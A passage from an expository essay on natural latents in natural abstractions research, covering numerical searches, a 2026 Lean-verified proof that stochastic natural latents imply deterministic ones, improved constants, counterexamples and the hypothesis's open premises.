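That limit is also a drawback. Suppose L is normally the block of bits that X and Y share, but one time in a hundred it also includes a thousand random bits that only Y contains. The redundancy error I(L;Y|X) is 10 bits, while the Jensen-Shannon version is at most 0.01 bits. The translation theorems bound one agent's uncertainty, in bits, about another's latent, so they require I(L;Y|X) to be small, which a small Jensen-Shannon error doesn't guarantee. KL errors also add up across independent parts of a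 system, but Jensen-Shannon errors can't, because the error for the whole system never exceeds 1 bit.

Lorell left open whether the rest of the theory should switch to the new measure. The theorem covers only resampling, and L′ can still be noisy. Even under Jensen-Shannon divergence, proving that a deterministic latent exists would require another argument to remove the noise.

### The correction to the 2025 paper

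Wentworth and Lorell posted their rewritten paper on 4 September 2025, two weeks after the supposed proof. In the introduction, they wrote that they could now use deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality". They later added a correction there, saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

The correction did not affect the paper's theorems, because they take a deterministic natural latent as a premise and never use the conjecture. But it mattered for an agent like Alice, whose latent is the exact bias of a coin. She could no longer assume that some deterministic latent was nearly as good as hers, so she had no general reason to expect the theorems to apply to her observables.

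Gillen and Harwood still expected the conjecture to be true, and Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, described how they were trying to prove it.

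## Numerical searches for a counterexample

To test the conjecture, Gillen and Harwood fixed a joint distribution of X and Y and searched separately for the stochastic and deterministic latents with the lowest total error. They then divided the deterministic latent's error by the stochastic latent's. The conjecture holds if this ratio stays at or below some constant C for every distribution. The largest ratio they reported in January 2026 was about 1.82.

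Refuting the conjecture would require a family of pairs whose ratios grow without limit, like the family that refuted the resampling lemma. No single distribution could have refuted it, because in the exact case both totals are zero, so every other pair has a finite ratio and gives only a lower bound on C. For example, a pair with a ratio of 50 would show only that C is at least 50.

### Constant and copy latents

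Three deterministic latents are available for any X and Y, and each has only one error. A constant has a mediation error of I(X;Y). A copy of X mediates perfectly but has a redundancy error of H(X|Y), and a copy of Y likewise has a redundancy error of H(Y|X).

The best deterministic latent therefore has a total error of at most

min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)].

For a noisy bit with flip probability q, the constant has an error of 1 − h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of the flip, and either copy has an error of h(q). At q = 0.1, these are the 0.531 and 0.469 bits found earlier. The two errors are equal at q ≈ 0.110, where h(q) is half a bit. A copy has the smaller error when there is less noise, and the constant does when there is more.

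Other functions of X and Y could do better than these three. Gillen and Harwood note that if L is any function of the pair, then H(L|Y) is at most H(X|Y), because once we know Y, L depends only on X. They also give I(X;Y) as the worst possible mediation error for such a function, but this is wrong in general. For example, if X and Y are independent fair coin flips and L records whether they match, I(X;Y) is zero but the mediation error is one bit. The bound above doesn't depend on this claim.

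For the noisy bit, no function of the pair does better than both a copy and a constant. A comment on *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* contains a short argument for this by the language model Claude Opus 5. The four possible pairs form a ring, (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), in which neighbours share the value of X or the value of Y. If L differs between two neighbours, someone who sees only their shared value still has h(q) bits of uncertainty about L. Each value occurs half the time, so this adds h(q)/2 to the total error. A function that isn't constant must change at least twice around the ring, so its redundancy errors add up to at least h(q), the same total as for a copy of X.

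### The search over two-valued variables

In the simplest search, the observables X and Y and the latent L each take two values. Gillen and Harwood mostly kept both observables at even odds, which leaves their joint distribution with one free parameter, the flip probability q. The latent has four free parameters, one probability for each pair of values of X and Y.

When the noise level q is above one quarter, the best stochastic latent found is a constant. With less noise, the best latent found, L, depends on whether X and Y agree. If they agree, L takes their common value, except with a small probability s of taking the opposite value. If they disagree, L is a fair coin flip. The table gives total errors in bits.

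| Flip probability q | Constant | Copy | Best stochastic latent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.269 | 1.75 |
| 0.110 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.390 | 0.610 | 0.281 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

The ratio peaks at 1.818, where the constant and the copy are tied. At that point, a deterministic latent has to switch abruptly from one to the other, while a stochastic latent can lie between them. At the peak, s is about 5 percent, and the stochastic latent has a mediation error of 0.072 bits and redundancy errors of 0.102 bits each.

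Gillen and Harwood also varied the probabilities of X and Y. In that case, the three simple latents are not always the best deterministic ones, though the bound isn't extremely loose. The ratio didn't rise above 1.82.

### Total error and largest error

These ratios compare total errors, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 bounty problem* (2025) concerned the largest of the three errors, which gives different numbers. For a noisy bit with q = 0.1008, a comment under the bounty describes a stochastic latent whose three errors are each about 0.09 bits. The largest error for a copy of X is 0.47 bits, more than five times as large.

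A better deterministic latent for this purpose is "X and Y are both 1". Its redundancy error is 0.236 bits for each observable, and its mediation error is below 0.01 bits. Its largest error is therefore half the copy's and about 2.6 times the stochastic latent's, although its total error is slightly higher than the copy's. The commenter reported that a random-restart search easily found other distributions with ratios above 5, but the search compared only a short list of deterministic latents, so better ones may exist.

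If a constant C works for total errors, then 3C works for largest errors. When every stochastic error is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 3Cε, and each of its errors is therefore at most 3Cε.

### The missing step in the two-valued proof

Gillen and Harwood came close to a proof for two-valued variables at even odds. They assumed that the best stochastic latent has the form their search had found, with a coin flip when X and Y disagree. That left only s to choose, and they used the computer algebra system Mathematica to find its best value, which is a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. They then checked that any small change to the latent, including changes outside the assumed form, raises the total error, so the latent is a local minimum.

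They hadn't shown that it is the global minimum. If a very different latent had a much lower error, the true ratio would be higher than 1.82. They expected that someone could finish the proof by finding every other latent at which the gradient is zero and checking that its error is larger.

An existing theorem in information theory supplies the missing step by another route. For the noisy bit, we can write the total error of any latent as

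3·I(X,Y;L) + 2·H(X|L) + 2·H(Y|L) − 3 − h(q).

So it is enough to know the smallest possible I(X,Y;L) for each choice of H(X|L) and H(Y|L). Gray and Wyner conjectured the answer for noisy bits in 1974, while studying how to compress two variables into one common stream and two private ones. *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources* (Yu, 2022) proves this conjecture. According to Yu, the problem stayed open for nearly fifty years because it isn't convex and because setting the gradient to zero gives equations with many logarithms, which are hard to solve. The proof instead introduces an auxiliary distribution, then drops the requirement that the latent reproduce the distribution of X and Y. The auxiliary distribution is chosen so that the resulting bound is still exact.

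Yu's formula covers latents with any number of values, but we need only one family to minimize the total error. Where the formula requires latents outside this family, we can always lower the total by moving towards it. The family consists of fair bits with two parameters, s, as before, and t, the probability that L equals Y when X and Y differ. For any fixed s, the total is a convex function of t and is unchanged when t is replaced with 1 − t. The minimum is therefore at t = ½, which is the coin flip that Gillen and Harwood assumed.

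Only s remains. Let a = q/2 + (1 − q)s, which is the probability that L differs from X. The total is then

4h(a) − 3(1 − q)h(s) − 3q − h(q),

and its derivative is zero when

4·log[(1 − a)/a] = 3·log[(1 − s)/s].

One solution is s = ½, which makes L pure noise and so equivalent to a constant. At most one solution lies below ½, and it exists only when q is less than ¼. When it exists, it gives the minimum. These results match the latent and the switching point from the numerical search.

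The ring argument determines the deterministic total, so both totals now depend only on q, and the maximum of their ratio is 1.818. The conjecture therefore holds with C = 1.82 for noisy bits at even odds. The result also confirms that the best total error for a single pair with q = 0.1 is 0.269 bits.

### Why the simple bounds don't extend to larger variables

Gillen and Harwood hoped to prove the general case by showing that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)]. One of the three simple latents would then always be good enough.

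The strings that share k bits and each have k private bits rule this out. All three quantities equal k, but the shared block is an exact natural latent, so the lowest stochastic error is zero. A reader raised this objection under the post, and its authors accepted it.

The same problem occurs with only three values per variable. Suppose X and Y are both 1 half the time, and otherwise each is independently 2 or 3 with equal probability. I(X;Y) is 1 bit, and H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are each half a bit, so the simple bound is half a bit. But the indicator of whether X equals 1 is an exact natural latent. A copy of X includes both shared and private information, and a constant discards both. A general proof needs a deterministic latent that can keep the shared information without the private information.

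Both examples have a perfect deterministic latent, so neither counts against the conjecture. They only rule out proofs that use just the constant and the copies as candidate deterministic latents.

Gillen and Harwood also tried treating a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. For example, a latent might copy X half the time and otherwise be a constant. KL divergence is convex, so the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average of the errors of its parts. That bounds the stochastic error from above, whereas the proof needed a bound from below. Known inequalities that run in the other direction gave results of the form

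stochastic error ≥ k × deterministic error − c,

where k and c are positive constants. The subtracted c makes this useless for good latents. If the stochastic error is close to zero, the inequality still allows a deterministic error of about c/k. The approach also didn't cover the mediation error, which isn't convex in the same way.

### Three-valued variables and what the search could miss

For variables with three values each, Gillen and Harwood nested one search inside another. The outer search used Bayesian optimization to choose each new distribution based on the results so far. For each distribution, the inner search looked for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic one. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but these came from an inner search that had stopped at a poor local minimum.

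The true maximum ratio for three-valued variables must be at least 1.818, the ratio reached with two-valued variables, because setting the probability of each variable's third value to zero reduces the problem to the two-valued one. Tens of hours of automated searching found only 1.79, slightly less than a value Gillen and Harwood already knew was possible.

Local minima can distort the ratio in either direction. The ratio comes out too high if the inner search misses the best deterministic latent, but a surprisingly high ratio prompts another check. Missing the best stochastic latent is harder to catch, because it makes the ratio too low and can hide a real counterexample.

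Deterministic latents are easier to check exhaustively than stochastic ones when X and Y take few values. A deterministic latent that is a function of X and Y sorts the possible pairs into groups. There are 15 ways to do this for two-valued variables, 21,147 for three-valued ones, and more than 10 billion for four-valued ones. A stochastic latent can use any probabilities, and it may also need more values than the observables have. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that a latent never needs more than two values beyond the number of possible pairs, which is a limit of 6 for two-valued observables and 11 for three-valued ones. Choosing an 11-valued latent means setting 90 probabilities, compared with 4 in the two-valued search.

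Searches over small alphabets also leave out most of the systems that motivated the conjecture, such as long batches of coin flips. Repeating a small example can't raise the ratio, because n independent copies multiply the lowest stochastic error by exactly n and the lowest deterministic error by at most n. A system with a higher ratio would need structure that doesn't break down into small independent parts, and finding the best latent quickly gets harder as the number of values grows.

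A search could also miss a counterexample that requires extreme probabilities. In the example with three alarms, resampling multiplies the error by a factor that has no upper limit but grows too slowly for an ordinary search to detect. If the ratio between deterministic and stochastic errors grew that slowly, it would appear to level off near 2 in a search over ordinary probabilities.

Gillen and Harwood called their results "moderately strong evidence" for the conjecture. That is reasonable for the claim that some constant exists, since nothing they tried made the ratio increase. The searches were less reliable for estimating the constant's value, because a later comment on *Redux* reported a lower bound of 1.948, higher than any ratio either search had found.

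## The machine-checked proof of 2026 and what it establishes

On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof that for every good stochastic natural latent there is a deterministic one whose total error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. Language models found the proof, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified it. In January, Gillen and Harwood had speculated that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

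### The theorem

There is a number C such that, for any observables X and Y with finitely many values, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C·[I(X;Y|L) + I(L;Y|X) + I(L;X|Y)]

for every latent L.

The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the right side is C times the total error of L as a stochastic one. The same C works for every distribution, however many values X and Y have, and for each distribution a single Γ works for every L. The single Γ needs no extra proof, because there are only finitely many functions of X and Y, apart from relabelling. If each L has some function that satisfies the inequality, then the function with the lowest total error satisfies it for every L.

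Since Γ is a function of X and Y, H(Γ|X,Y) is zero, and Γ's deterministic errors equal its stochastic errors. The theorem therefore shows that allowing only deterministic functions of the observables raises the total error of the best latent by at most a factor of C.

If each stochastic error is at most ε, Lorell's first value of C, 1771, guarantees only that each deterministic error is at most 5313ε. Wentworth and Lorell had offered their bounty for a bound of about 2ε or 3ε.

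### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's axioms and earlier definitions and theorems.

Lorell spent about a month trying ways to use language models to translate the conjecture into Lean and prove it there. The proof is so unwieldy that Lorell didn't write it out in prose, and he said after publishing it that he hadn't studied its internals very carefully. Without the Lean check, there would have been little reason to trust it. Another researcher had spent around two weeks prompting the model Claude Fable to prove the conjecture, which produced a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant. When the researcher asked the model to formalize the argument in Lean, it found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the researcher gave up without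 knowing how much of the argument was correct.

Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the first. The kernel also accepts proofs that rely on unproved assumptions, so the manual recommends printing the list of axioms behind a theorem. A complete proof should depend on at most three standard axioms. An unfinished step appears in the list as an additional axiom.

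The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, which might contain code that interferes with the checking. It recommends a tool called comparator for such proofs. According to comparator's documentation, a person first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file and can leave the proof blank. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, runs it through the kernel again, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file.

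The statement itself could still be wrong. A language model might prove something slightly different from what its user intended, for example by adding an assumption that makes the proof easier. One commenter on Lorell's proof had already formalized the conjecture in Lean, independently and without using AI. The commenter derived that version from Lorell's proof with a small amount of connecting code, and comparator accepted the result.

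The kernel can have bugs too. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the notes of 28 July describe another found by Ramana Kumar. Either would have let a malicious program prove any statement, including a false one, and the second could get past comparator. Both exploits depend on code written to trick the kernel, so they give no particular reason to doubt Lorell's theorem.

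### From 1771 to 96

Other researchers soon lowered the constant, again with language models. Claude Fable brought it down to 698, and a later proof reached 96. A reader's AI model rebuilt the 698 proof from scratch and found that it depended only on the three standard axioms, but that the general theorem in Lorell's code still gave 1771 rather than 698.

The 698 proof uses the maximal correlation of X and Y, which is the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y. For variables with finitely many values, the maximal correlation is 1 exactly when they have more than one block, because X and Y then each determine the block. A few rare links between blocks merge them into one but leave the maximal correlation close to 1. The maximal correlation can therefore detect nearly separate blocks, which the proof for exact natural latents could not.

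The smallest constant C that works for every distribution is between 1.948 and 96. When Lorell published the theorem, his numerical tests suggested a value of about 1.838, but another researcher then proved that it is at least 1.948. Lorell expected it to be between about 2 and 5.

Lorell wanted a smaller constant partly because a proof of one would probably be more informative. If the true value is 2, a proof that gives 500 must use loose bounds, and may not explain why a deterministic latent exists. When a commenter asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, Lorell had no idea but hoped a simpler proof would show why.

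He also wanted a constructive proof, which would give a method for constructing Γ. We can already find the best Γ by checking every function of X and Y, but only when the observables take very few values. A method that started from Alice's stochastic latent would let her replace it without that search. Nobody appears to have published a short proof or a constructive one yet.

### More than two observables

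With help from GPT-5.6, another researcher proved a version in Lean for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on their number. The first proof covered only weak redundancy, where any n − 1 of the n observables are enough to recover the latent. The researcher had meant to prove it for strong redundancy, where any single observable is enough, and noticed only after announcing the result that the theorem Lean had correctly checked was not quite the intended one. The researcher then added proofs for strong redundancy and for every case in between, where any m of the observables are enough.

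For strong redundancy, we can derive most of the result by hand from the two-observable theorem. Suppose L has mediation error at most ε, and strong-redundancy error at most ε for each observable. Let X be the first observable and Y all the others together.

1. L's total error for X and Y is at most 3ε, so the theorem provides a function Γ with a total error of at most 3Cε.
2. L mediates between X and Y to within ε, so the central inequality gives H(Γ|L) ≤ (3C + 1)ε.
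3. Any other observable Xⱼ gives nearly as much information about L as all the observables together. Therefore H(Γ|Xⱼ) ≤ H(Γ|L) + I(Γ;L|Xⱼ) ≤ (3C + 2)ε.

Every observable therefore nearly determines Γ, and the bound doesn't grow with n. A similar argument shows that, given Γ, each observable has at most (6C + 4)ε bits of mutual information with the rest. The full mediation error is a sum of such terms over the observables, so its bound grows with n. The argument doesn't cover weak redundancy, because step 1 requires the first observable alone to be informative about L.

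### When the bound says something new

A constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y are always available as deterministic latents, with total errors of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) respectively. The theorem therefore establishes something new only if C times the stochastic error is less than all three.

Suppose each of these three errors is 100 bits. The table shows how good a stochastic latent must be before the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent better than the simple ones.

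| Value of C | Stochastic total error must be below |
|---|---|
| 1771 | 0.056 bits |
| 698 | 0.143 bits |
| 96 | 1.04 bits |
| 1.948, if it could be reached | 51 bits |

With C = 96, the theorem's bound improves on the simple latents only if the stochastic error is less than about 1 percent of the smallest simple error. Noisy bits are far from meeting this condition. When each bit flips one time in ten, the best stochastic latent has a total error of 0.269 bits per pair. The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 26 bits per pair, but a copy of X has an error of 0.469 bits. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because all of these errors grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

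The bound is also too loose for the unknown bias of a coin. For two batches of 1000 flips, the best stochastic latent described earlier was a third batch, with a total error of about 0.62 bits. Multiplying by 96 gives a bound of 60 bits, but a constant latent does much better because the batches share only 3.9 bits. The shared information grows so slowly that each batch would need more than 10³⁶ flips before the theorem could guarantee anything better than a constant latent. Rounding the pooled frequency of heads gives a deterministic latent with an error of about 1.25 bits, twice that of the third batch. If C were close to 2, the theorem would guarantee a latent about that good.

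The theorem is informative when X and Y share a lot of information and the stochastic latent is nearly perfect. Suppose again that X and Y each contain 25 noisy readings of each of a million hidden bits. The hidden bits have a total stochastic error below 2 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 192 bits. X and Y share nearly a million bits, so that error is relatively small. We already knew that majority votes would work here. The theorem is more useful when a stochastic latent is that good but nobody knows how to round it to a deterministic one.

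### A stronger version that fails

The theorem bounds only the total error, so Γ could have a larger mediation error than L and make up for it with smaller redundancy errors. The researcher who later proved the version for many observables found this unsatisfying and wanted a stronger result, in which Γ would mediate at least as well as L:

I(X;Y|Γ) ≤ I(X;Y|L),

while its redundancy errors would add up to at most some constant times those of L.

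The language model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample based on the noisy bit. X is a fair bit, and Y is a copy that flips with probability q. Let L reveal X with probability λ and otherwise be blank, with an independent coin deciding which. When L is blank, it explains none of the dependence between X and Y, and when it reveals X, it explains all of it. Its errors are therefore

- a mediation error of (1 − λ)·I(X;Y),
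- a redundancy error of λ·h(q) for someone who sees only Y, where h(q) is the entropy of the flip, and
- no redundancy error for someone who sees only X.

A constant has a mediation error of I(X;Y), which is slightly too high, so Γ can't be constant. By the ring argument for noisy bits, every nonconstant function of X and Y has redundancy errors that add up to at least h(q). This bound is 1/λ times L's redundancy error, and we can make λ as small as we like.

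For example, suppose that q is 0.1 and λ is 0.01. L has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits and a mediation error of 0.526 bits, compared with a mediation error of 0.531 bits for a constant. A deterministic latent with a mediation error as low as L's has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times as much as L's.

The counterexample works because a stochastic latent can choose between a constant and a copy of X by flipping a weighted coin. If the latent records the outcome of the flip, each of its errors is the weighted average of the errors of the two options, so changing the coin's weight can produce any compromise between them. A single noisy pair has only 15 deterministic latents that are functions of X and Y, and none of them falls between the constant and the copy in the way this version requires.

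Mixing doesn't cause the same problem for Lorell's theorem. The total error of a mixture is the average of the total errors of its two parts, so it can't be lower than the smaller of those errors. If both parts are deterministic, at least one of them has a total error no higher than the mixture's.

The stronger version fails only because it requires Γ's mediation error to be no higher than L's. If Γ's mediation error may be 0.05 bits higher, a constant qualifies whenever λ is below about 0.094, and the cost ratio in this family never exceeds about 11. If Γ may have twice L's mediation error, the ratio never exceeds 2. These weaker versions might hold for every distribution, but we can't determine that from this family alone.

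Another possible strengthening compares w·(mediation error) + (redundancy errors) for the two kinds of latent, where w is a weight. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. It implies a bound for every other weight, but with a constant of C·max(w, 1/w), so C = 96 becomes 960 when w = 10. Whether one constant works for all weights remains open.

A deterministic latent can also mix options if the system has many similar parts. With 100 noisy pairs, for example, Γ can reveal only the first bit of X. Its errors exactly equal those of a stochastic latent that reveals each bit of X with probability 0.01.

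A standard coding argument from information theory extends this to any stochastic latent L. For n independent copies of X and Y, we make a random list of slightly more than 2^(n·I(X,Y;L)) strings of latent values. Γ records which string best fits the observed values of all the copies. Someone who sees only the X values can narrow the list to about 2^(n·I(L;Y|X)) strings, so Γ's redundancy error is about n·I(L;Y|X), the same as for n separate copies of L. The other two errors also match, apart from terms that become negligible per copy. So as n grows, the ratio of the best deterministic total error to the best stochastic one approaches 1.

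### What the theorem restores

Wentworth and Lorell had to retract the generality they had claimed for their deterministic translation theorems. The new theorem restores that generality up to the factor C.

Suppose that Alice has a stochastic natural latent L with a total error of T. The theorem gives her a deterministic latent Γ with a total error of at most CT. It doesn't mention any resemblance between the two, but the inequalities behind the uniqueness theorems show that they must be close. L mediates, so it nearly determines Γ:

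H(Γ|L) ≤ (C + 1)T.

Γ mediates too, so it contains nearly everything that L reveals about the observables:

I(L;X,Y|Γ) ≤ (C + 1)T.

L is therefore Γ plus something close to noise, much as an exact stochastic natural latent is the block label plus noise. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, he has at most CT bits of uncertainty about Γ. This bound doesn't require assuming that his latent and Alice's interact only through the observables. But it applies to Γ rather than L, so Alice may have to give up details of L, such as the later digits of a coin's bias.

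The theorem also helps with finding natural latents in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out that stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to test for. If each of three variables mediates between the other two, any of them is a stochastic natural latent for the other two. The theorem then guarantees that those two also have a deterministic natural latent, with a total error at most C times as large.

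The theorem implies that if the best function of X and Y has a total error of D, no stochastic latent can have a total error below D/C. So we can estimate the lowest stochastic error to within a factor of C by checking a finite list of functions. For the noisy bit with q = 0.1, D is 0.469 bits, so with C = 96 every latent has a total error of at least 0.0049 bits. This bound is slightly better than the earlier one of 0.004 bits but still far below the true minimum of 0.269 bits.

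The researcher who extended the theorem to many observables doubts that it is particularly important compared with other problems in natural abstractions research. The theorem turns one kind of natural latent into another, but it doesn't show that any particular system has either kind. A long string of noisy pairs has no good natural latent of either kind, whatever the value of C.

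## What the claim of converging concepts needs besides these theorems

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about what many different minds learn, whereas the theorems describe what follows once certain latents exist. To get from the theorems to the hypothesis, we need four premises:

- The world supplies natural latents over the variables that matter to the agents.
- The agents make the same predictions about those variables, or nearly the same.
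- The variables inside the agents' models satisfy the conditions in the theorems.
- The errors are small enough for translated concepts to be useful.

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is already the default in practice. They point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain concepts people can recognise, and that researchers can often merge two networks into one that works. All the studies they cite predate 2025.

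The argument from language is the strongest of these. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. A child who considered every possible way of sorting them into dogs and other things would need a label for nearly every image. Children manage with about five labeled images, so they must start with a short list of candidate concepts, and the adults who teach them must have a similar list. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but the lists might be similar because people have the same kind of brain, have the same senses, or see things at the same range of sizes.

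The best-known critiques of the hypothesis, including Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* (2023), are older than natural latents. One reviewer objected that an earlier theorem of Wentworth's applied only to infinitely many variables, and so could not explain the concept of a window when there are finitely many windows. The natural latent theorems avoid this objection because they apply to as few as two observables and allow errors, but they don't establish whether windows have a natural latent.

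### Gases, magnets and dogs

The clearest case for the first premise comes from physics. In *The Plan*, an annual account of his research strategy, Wentworth considers a box of gas whose molecules keep colliding. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If the factor were 100, fifteen collisions would multiply the uncertainty by 10³⁰. An observer who starts with any uncertainty soon has no useful information about individual molecules, but still knows the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Wentworth argues in the 2025 edition that this would hold equally for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas, not the observer's mind. He calls this the "territory-first" approach.

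Let X and Y be measurements of the gas at two well-separated times. We can recover the energy from either, and chaos makes the other details independent, so the energy is a natural latent. This holds only because the measurements have limited precision. In classical mechanics, the exact state at one time determines the exact state at every later time, so the energy doesn't mediate between exact states. The latent therefore depends on the observers' limits, although every physically possible observer is limited enough for the energy to be a natural latent.

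The Ising model, physicists' standard model of a magnet, is a large grid of tiny magnets that each tend to line up with their neighbours. If the tendency is weak, distant regions are independent and a constant is a natural latent. If it is strong, most of the magnets point the same way, and any large region shows which way. That direction is then a natural latent with two values. At the critical point between these cases, regions of every size are correlated with others nearby but don't reliably agree, so neither latent works well.

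The concept of a dog involves two kinds of latent. Whether an animal is a dog is a latent over its features, since its face, its bark and its genome are each enough to identify the species. The general properties of dogs are a latent over many dogs. A single dog may have three legs, so it is a poor guide to how many legs dogs usually have, but estimates from two random groups of a thousand dogs would be nearly the same.

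The errors in these examples differ a lot. The common direction of a magnet and the species of an animal have a few well-separated values, so their errors can be tiny. Temperature varies continuously, and the lowest total error for such a quantity is about 0.62 bits, by the earlier calculation for Gaussian measurements. But a cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules. If we initially know the temperature to within about 10 percent, the exact states of two such volumes share nearly 30 bits of information about it, so the error is about 2 percent of what they share. The general properties of dogs include many continuous quantities, such as average height and the frequency of each gene variant. Each independent quantity adds error, and a thousand dogs don't determine any of them nearly as precisely as a cubic centimetre of air determines its temperature. Two people's concepts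 of a dog can therefore match well enough for conversation even when the total error is hundreds of bits.

### Information that only many parts reveal together

The gas and the magnet are favourable examples because each large region contains the same information. In other systems, no small part contains the shared information. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and X₃ records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so only a constant can satisfy strong redundancy exactly, and a constant leaves 1 bit of joint dependence unexplained. Under weak redundancy, the entire triple counts as a natural latent because any two bits determine the third, but it doesn't summarise anything.

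*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* illustrates this problem with a dog made of atoms. You can't tell from any single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so the animal's species isn't redundant across atoms. The usual solution is to choose larger parts, such as pieces of tissue that contain DNA, or successive stretches of a video. That works for dogs, but in a precisely engineered machine, there might be no small part from which you could tell what the whole machine is doing.

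It wouldn't be enough to require instead that most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms reveal the latent. In cryptography, for example, a secret-sharing scheme can divide a message among many parts so that any 2 percent of the parts reveal it but any smaller number reveal nothing about it. The message would pass the new redundancy test, but it doesn't mediate, because anyone who knows the message and slightly fewer than 2 percent of the parts can work out all the others.

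*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* proposes treating such joint information as an extra variable and then looking for redundancy in the enlarged set. This makes the description longer. Two independent bits have an entropy of 2 bits, but adding a record of whether they match gives three variables of 1 bit each. The post suggests a way to avoid this double counting but describes the idea as possibly confused.

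### Choosing the variables and the scale

The theorems also assume that the agents divide the observables into the same parts. Suppose a system consists of four bits, a, a, b and b, where a and b are independent coin flips. If Alice puts one a and one b in each part, her natural latent is the pair (a, b), which contains 2 bits. If Bob puts both copies of a in one part and both copies of b in the other, his parts are independent and his natural latent is a constant. Both latents are exact and both agents assign the same probability to every outcome, but the latents share no information.

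Wentworth and Lorell reply that good concepts don't depend much on this choice. We pick out nearly the same animals as dogs whether we go by their genomes or by their faces and fur. That is a reason to trust concepts that survive many different divisions of the data, but surviving them is an additional requirement, which a natural latent for one division need not meet.

The theorems don't rank latents by importance, so the claim also needs an account of which ones agents learn. A hundred dogs have more than 10³⁰ subsets, and each subset could have a latent of its own, such as the properties shared by grey dogs with three legs. No agent could learn all of them. One commenter similarly objected that a realistic model of the world would contain natural latents for countless obscure species of microbe that nobody needs to discuss. The usual answer is that some latents apply to much larger parts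 of the world than others, so an agent has a reason to learn the widely applicable ones first.

A critic of the hypothesis argued in 2026 that physics has no single set of concepts, because even the standard example of a reduction, from thermodynamics to the statistics of molecules, requires choosing which details to ignore. The critic adds that the limits connecting classical physics with quantum physics, or one scale with another, are often abrupt, so physics is a patchwork of theories with different concepts. This is a strong objection to the idea that all intelligent observers will end up with the same complete list of concepts, but a weaker one to natural latents, because the theory allows different latents for different observables. Two agents who observe cubic centimetres of a gas could share the concept of temperature even if an agent who tracked a few molecules had no use for it.

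*The Plan* lists other things natural latents don't provide. They specify what information one part of a system has about another, but not how to represent it. They may show which variables belong in a law such as the gas law, but not what the law is. Wentworth calls them a "foothold" and says his main work has moved on to finding the next one.

### Layered systems and Condensation

Many familiar kinds are nested, and a single natural latent can't describe them. Suppose we observe two firs and two acacias. Each observation consists of 10 bits common to all four trees, 10 bits common to its species and 10 bits of its own. A latent containing only the bits common to all four leaves 10 bits of dependence between the firs and another 10 between the acacias. If we add both species' bits to the latent, no single tree determines it, because each tree lacks the other species' bits. So the four trees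 have no exact natural latent.

Smaller groups do have a natural latent. The 10 common bits are a natural latent for a fir and an acacia. Given those bits, the firs' species bits are a natural latent for the two firs. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* builds a hierarchy this way, in which each shared factor is a natural latent for the variables below it, given the other factors above them.

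The construction applies only to what the post calls "well-abstracting universes", and it assumes that functions of the variables can extract the information they share. Noisy pairs violate that assumption, because no function extracts exactly what they have in common. A useful hierarchy also has to be sparse. Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets, and if most of them shared something that no larger subset did, the hierarchy would be no simpler than the raw data. This suggests a narrower claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis, namely that good natural latents exist in sparse, layered systems and may not exist elsewhere. How much of the world is sparse and layered is an empirical question.

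Eisenstat's theory of condensation uses such a hierarchy from the start. Abram Demski's introduction to *Condensation* (2025) contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which is about how to encode information when we have to encode all of it. Condensation is about organising information so that we can retrieve only the part we need. *Condensation and relevance* compares this to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find the books they need for a given question.

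In the theory, each model has a score for every set of observables. The score is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to at least one observable in the set, counting only what each latent adds to those above it in the hierarchy. It can't be lower than the entropy of the observables themselves. For a single fir, the layered model scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 bits, which equals the fir's entropy. For a fir and an acacia, the score and the entropy are both 50 bits. A model that kept all 70 bits about the four trees in one latent would score 70 bits for a single fir.

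The layered model scores perfectly on every set of trees, so Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies to it. Condensation can therefore guarantee agreement about the four trees even though they have no natural latent as a group.

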